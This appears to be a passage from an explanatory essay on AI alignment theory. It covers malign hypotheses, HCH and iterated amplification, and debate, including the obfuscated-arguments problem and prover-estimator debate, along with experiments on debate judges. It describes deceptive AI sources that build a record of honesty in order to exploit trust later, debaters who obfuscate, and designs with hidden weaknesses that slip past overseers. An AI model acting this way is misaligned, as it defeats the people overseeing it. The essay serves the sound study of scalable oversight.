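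The bound on log loss gives some further reassurance. Each time the hostile hypothesis gives the truth a probability of only 1 in 1,024, it loses 10 bits to the honest one. If it starts with a lead of 150 bits, it can make about fifteen such misleading predictions before the two are level. Fifteen bad forecasts would hardly matter in a weather system, but a single bad answer could do permanent harm when an oracle is helping to make irreversible decisions. And if nobody ever learns the right answer to a question, a misleading answer to it doesn't reduce the hypothesis's lead at all.

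In 2021 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda described a more cautious learner that could help. It imitates a person. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses gives to the person taking that action, and takes the action with only that probability. The rest of the time it asks the person what to do. If one hypothesis gives an action a 95 per cent chance and another gives it 0.01 per cent, the learner takes it at most 0.01 per cent of the time. As long as the plausible set includes an honest hypothesis, a hostile one can make the learner ask more often but can't make it act dangerously. But if the honest hypothesis starts with 2^-150 times the weight of the others, the set has to include so many hypotheses to keep it that the learner may ask for help almost constantly.

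### Momentum or fitness?

Whether any of this matters for real AI systems depends on how closely they will resemble the ideal, which has long been disputed. In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo used the name *realism about rationality* for a mindset he thought was common in the rationalist community, the movement around LessWrong. He was sceptical of it, and felt that this was closely tied to his scepticism about research on the theory of ideal agents. He asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact equation. Fitness is just as important to biology, but no one can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits, because fitness depends on the organism's whole body and environment.

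According to Ngo, a realist will find it natural to think that there is a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, and that any given evidence justifies one particular degree of belief, even for a thinker with limited computing power. A realist will also expect an idealised process of reflection to reach much the same conclusions wherever it starts, which indirect normativity requires. Ngo didn't count AIXI as a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, just as he wouldn't count physics as a simple and powerful description of biology. His main reason for doubt was that human minds, animal minds and neural networks all look messy.

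Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, thought this confused a theory of minds in general with a description of one mind. There can be a fairly simple theory of how planets form continents, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. She also argued that rationality is in a sense more fundamental than physics, because people use it to find the right physics, and so Occam's razor is a reason to expect a simple theory of it.

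Another participant objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. Strassen's method for multiplying matrices is more complicated than the school method, and the asymptotically faster ones that followed are far more complicated still. Kosoy replied that there may be a simple best algorithm that people haven't found, or an endless series of better and more complicated ones. In the second case, a theory could still explain why the series is endless and how performance depends on an algorithm's length and computing time. Legg's theorem about predictors is a small example of such a theory.

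Ngo accepted that an abstract theory may exist, but doubted that it would be useful. You can learn from a theory of evolution that species adapt faster when they reproduce sexually, but it won't help you design a better bird. Kosoy preferred to compare AI with cars. Engineers who relied on trial and error might never notice a fault that makes one car in a million explode, but chemistry and thermodynamics would help them predict it.

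Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of ideal agents, rejected the label because he thought rationality was probably closer to fitness than to momentum. He didn't see this as a reason to give up, since biologists still benefit from understanding evolution. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that people can build complicated things only on theories that make very precise predictions, because small errors multiply as ideas build on one another. Demski answered that security arguments need only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than an accurate model of every attacker. But he was pessimistic about whether the theory would be ready in time.

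By 2020 Ngo thought a different summary captured his point better than the original essay. He wrote that the core disagreement is about how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems people are worried about. This is an improvement because the question no longer depends on what it means for rationality to be "real", and people can ask it about one theorem at a time.

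Some theorems, such as the convergence of Solomonoff's mixture and the long-run guarantees of logical induction, have very little bearing on practical systems, because they guarantee nothing about a system that people could run for a limited time. The bound on log loss is relevant in practice because it also covers small mixtures that an engineer can use today. It is hard to judge how much Christiano's hostile hypotheses matter in practice. They are a danger in the limit and probably no danger to a system too weak to simulate a universe, but they might become dangerous somewhere in between.

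Kosoy's best example is cryptography. Codemakers worked by trial and error for centuries, and in the 1940s Claude Shannon produced a mathematical theory of secrecy that ignored how long it takes to break a code. He proved what an attacker with unlimited computing power could do, but little about ciphers with short, convenient keys. Cryptography became a practical science in the 1970s, when researchers began to count the attacker's computing time. They still can't prove most of what they rely on, but they have traced the security of many systems back to a few conjectures that many people have tried and failed to refute. Kosoy hopes for a similar theory of AI, which would have to describe reasoners with limited time, unlike the ideals in these three plans.

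## Can many small steps of human reasoning replace an ideal reasoner?

Another group of plans starts from people instead of a mathematical ideal. A person with a few minutes to think is an unreliable source of answers, but other people can follow her reasoning. If enough people like her divided a hard question among themselves, the group might reason far better than any of its members.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", takes this idea to its limit. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2018) imagined a person with a machine that answers questions exactly as she would if she had the same machine. In effect, she can consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on. He thought HCH was the best precise model so far of a person's "enlightened judgment", though a problematic one.

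### A question for a tree of people

Suppose someone wants to know which day of the week 1 January 2100 will be, and nobody may work on the question for more than a few minutes. Five people could divide it up like this:

| Person | Question | What she does | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which day will 1 January 2100 be? | Asks persons 2, 3 and 5, then counts on from Saturday | Friday |
| 2 | Which day was 1 January 2000? | Looks it up | Saturday |
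| 3 | How many days separate the two dates? | Asks person 4, then adds 100 × 365 | 36,525 |
| 4 | How many leap years are there from 2000 to 2099? | Counts every fourth year | 25 |
| 5 | What remainder does 36,525 leave on division by 7? | Divides | 6 |

Only person 1 needs to know what the answers are for. If everyone asks ten sub-questions and the tree goes down ten levels, it contains about 11 billion people.

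Many different machines may satisfy the definition of an endless tree, as a user called cousin_it pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post. For example, if the person always passes her question on unchanged and repeats the reply, any set of answers fits. Limiting the number of calls removes this ambiguity. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, describes trees with such a limit and treats HCH as the case without one.

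Nobody can hire 11 billion people, so *iterated amplification* trains a model to replace the lower levels. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* describes its two alternating steps. In amplification, a person answers harder questions by passing sub-questions to the current model. In distillation, engineers train a new model to give the resulting answers directly. The new model is faster than the person and old model working together, but loses some of their ability. If training were perfect, ten rounds would produce a model that imitates the ten-level tree, and each training example would need only one person and ten calls to the previous model.

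Small errors can build up quickly, though. Suppose training adds errors to 1 per cent of answers in each round, and a person needs ten correct sub-answers from the previous model to answer a question. The first model is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the second about 10 per cent, and the third about two thirds. To prevent this, people would have to ask for the same information in several ways and compare the replies.

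The plan also relies on what Shah calls the *factored cognition hypothesis*, the claim that a big enough tree of thinkers, each with limited time, can do any task as well as you like. Sceptics doubt this because some tasks seem to need one person to hold a lot of context, or to have an insight that nobody can break into steps.

### Knowing whatever the network knows

A tree of people supervising a trained network needs all the knowledge the network has learned. Suppose the network designs a computer with a hidden weakness that an attacker could exploit. If recognizing that the attack would work takes knowledge that the network has and the people lack, they may approve the design.

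In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define what the tree would have to achieve. He did not ask it to be more accurate than the network about everything, because even learning a true fact can make some of a person's other beliefs less accurate. Instead, he asked which of the two an observer should trust. Write E for the observer's expectations, E₁ for the tree's and E₂ for the network's. The tree *epistemically dominates* the network if, for every quantity X and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

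E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ].

If the observer learns, for example, that the tree's estimate of the chance of a fault is 70 per cent and the network's is 90 per cent, she should settle on 70 per cent. The tree's estimate must already reflect everything useful in the network's estimate. A method is *universal* if its estimates can reflect everything useful in the output of any computation, while using only slightly more computing power than that computation.

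This standard is demanding because a trained program's success on past data is a reason to believe its output, even if nobody understands the program. The reasoning in the tree therefore has to cover what such a program implies.

### Ramanujan's goddess

Alex Zhu used Srinivasa Ramanujan as a hard case in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* Ramanujan wrote down nearly 3,900 mathematical results, many of them new, and credited his insight to his family's goddess. Later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them. Zhu accepted that a tree of people could check such results, but saw no reason to think that explicit steps could reproduce the intuitions that led to them.

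One of Zhu's examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. Ramanujan answered at once with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved every version of the puzzle.

This flash of insight does break into steps. The numbers on the left add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those on the right to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

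(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1.

This is a Pell equation, which mathematicians solve with continued fractions. The solutions include n = 8 with x = 6, n = 49 with x = 35, and n = 288 with x = 204. Only the last is in the right range. A commenter on Zhu's post thought an experienced mathematician could see the connection within a minute. The commenter also cited Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step.

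Berndt's view makes Ramanujan a weaker example than Zhu supposed. But Zhu's question doesn't depend on how one mathematician thought, because a trained network may have good intuitions that were never steps in anyone's argument.

### Trust by track record

Christiano replied that a universal reasoner may use an intuition "because it works". Someone in the tree can ask how often Ramanujan's earlier claims turned out to be true and trust his next one accordingly, without the tree having to rediscover his thoughts.

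Suppose people check 100 yes-or-no answers from some source and find them all right. Someone tossing a coin would manage this about once in 10^30 attempts, so luck is not a serious explanation. The source may always be right, or it may be right only where people can check. Both hypotheses predict the record perfectly, so by Bayes' theorem the odds between them stay the same, however long the record grows. Christiano proposed trusting the source on unchecked claims if the first hypothesis had the higher prior. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, worried that the second might still have a probability of almost 50 per cent. Christiano asked where that figure came from, and added that mistakes on unchecked questions would probably not be catastrophic unless the source was steering people towards some outcome.

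He did think the tree has to do more when an intuition implies facts that nobody can check against the same record. His main example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a table of numbers according to certain constraints and reading the forecast from one corner. Past forecasts can show that the corner entry is reliable, but they don't test the rest of the table, which may contain claims about other matters, such as whether a bank is hiding losses. To dominate the program, the tree has to work out what the other entries mean and whether to believe them.

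Christiano hoped that a careful Bayesian could do this by looking for an interpretation of the table that explains both why the entries obey their constraints and why the forecasts come true. As an invented example, one interpretation that explains both might take 50 bits, while two separate explanations take 40 bits each. The single interpretation is 30 bits shorter than the pair, so it starts with about a billion times the weight. Christiano called the discussion "pretty speculative", which seems fair because he had no formal account of the reasoning the tree would use.

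A good record doesn't protect against a source that tells the truth to gain trust and exploit it later. Like the simulated beings in Solomonoff's mixture, such a source would give the same answers as an honest one while it waited. Its answers don't reveal its plan, so the tree has to find the plan inside the source.

### Programming by hand

In a comment on Zhu's post, Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer an AI that proved theorems the way Ramanujan did. Christiano had assumed that the tree can dominate a computation with a budget of N by using a budget of kN, where k is a fairly small constant. Dai suspected that the required budget could grow much faster. For a computation of a billion steps, the tree would need two billion steps if k is 2, but a billion billion if the budget grows as N².

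He also raised a problem for amplification as a whole. If the people supervising training understand everything the network is doing, and each training step changes its weights only slightly, they are in effect programming it by an especially slow manual method. Ordinary programming would probably be faster, and Dai expected companies that let training find whatever works to be faster still. Amplification would then produce systems that people understand but that can't compete.

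Christiano answered that the supervisors need to know the facts the network has learned, but don't need to understand everything it does. He gave the example of fitting a line to data. The fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, yet fitting it is much easier than choosing the numbers by hand.

This answers the claim that supervision must amount to programming, but it doesn't show that supervision will take little work. Researchers worked hard to explain how small networks add numbers or solve mazes, and they have explained only parts of what large networks do. Another commenter suggested a weaker rule, under which people would reject any computation they couldn't understand within the budget kN. That would be safer, but they would lose every good method that takes longer to understand. Christiano wrote that he was much more worried about opaque computations that "just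 work" than about AI systems that design other AI systems.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to get the benefit of a large tree by looking at only one branch. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a person decides which one wins, and training rewards the winner.

In the calendar example, suppose one AI answers Friday and the other Thursday. They agree about everything except the number of leap years. The second AI says there are 24, because years ending in 00 don't count. The first replies that such years do count if they are divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year. The judge only needs to check that rule. In the ten-level tree, a debate would follow one path through ten levels instead of involving 11 billion people.

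The 2018 proposal included a theorem that, with perfect debaters, a judge with little time can settle any question a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, however long the computer took. But real debaters aren't perfect, and in 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest one can take advantage of this. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a feasible way to find its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime. He divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges, and claims that each range contains none. His opponent knows that exactly one of these claims is false, but she can't work out which one to attack without making progress on factoring the number.

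Here she could present the quick test as an argument of her own. On a question with no such test, the judge would see a long argument and an opponent who insists that it contains a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent would say the same about a sound argument. The problem also arose in experiments, though no one had designed it.

### Making the prover find the flaw

A method from 2024 avoids the problem by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large piece of software, they would have to explain how every part works, which would eliminate most of the savings in effort.

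*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the flaw. A *prover*, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. An *estimator*, Bob, only gives each subclaim a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins.

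In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9 per cent, which is consistent with exactly one being false. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she can't point to a probability that is clearly wrong.

The theorem has two parts. An honest Alice can win against any Bob if she has a suitable argument. An honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even if she obfuscates, and needs only about as much computing as she does. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice's against itself. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

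- The question breaks down into sub-questions, and whether the right answer is "yes" or "no", a proof of it exists that someone could check in a reasonable time with the help of human judgements.
- Those human judgements are right.
- Alice settles on a strategy first, and Bob adapts to it.
- For an honest Alice to win, she must be able to find at least one *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims.

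An argument in which all 1,000 subclaims must be true is unstable, because lowering the probability of each from 100 to 99.9 per cent makes the conclusion doubtful. Suppose instead that 1,000 tests support a conclusion and any 900 would be enough. Bob can then maintain that the conclusion is false only by giving the tests an average probability below about 90 per cent, which Alice can show is too low.

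Bob's guarantee doesn't need stability, so the method remains safe without it. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses the overall probability of each subclaim.

### True answers that lose

If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, Alice loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They add that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many vague judgements.

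Many answers can be checked even though they have no short explanation. A judge can multiply out AlphaEvolve's 48 products without knowing why 48 are enough, and a program can check every step of a formal proof. The difficult cases are answers that nobody can check directly and that depend on a long chain of informal reasoning. Christiano expected that some good ways of reasoning would have no clean argument in their favour. Debate would discourage an AI from giving answers it reached in these ways, even when the answers were right. People would have to do without those answers or trust the AI because of its record, which fails if the AI is waiting for a chance to deceive them. A company that rewarded its AI directly for results could still use these ways of reasoning, so Dai's worry about competition applies to debate too.

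### Experiments with judges

The theorem assumes that human judgements are right, and experiments with people can test this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that judges may defer too readily to a system they believe knows more than they do.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI advises the judge. The human judges had strong existing beliefs about COVID-19 and assessed factual claims about it. The study also tested language models that imitated judges with particular backgrounds and beliefs. With debate, these models were right 78.5 per cent of the time and the people 70.1 per cent. The models may have had an advantage, since their training data probably included a great deal about COVID-19.

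*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) tries to rule out this kind of prior knowledge. Its questions concern ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expertise. It reports five experiments with 507 people in total and over 40 with language models. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate. If debate made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. As the title states, weaker models did not improve in the same way.

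This is moderate evidence that debate helps people, though they were still wrong on more than two questions in five. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. But the p-value for that increase is 1.0, the highest possible, so the increase does not support the claim.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests a use of debate closer to the original proposal, in which a weak judge's verdicts become the rewards for training a stronger model. It also summarises a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues of four oversight games, including one about finding hidden weaknesses in code. Engels and colleagues rated the overseers and the systems they oversaw on a scale like the one used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent would expect to score about 9 per cent. With the same gap,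 oversight succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in debate and 9 to 14 per cent in the other three games. In all four games, the success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger.
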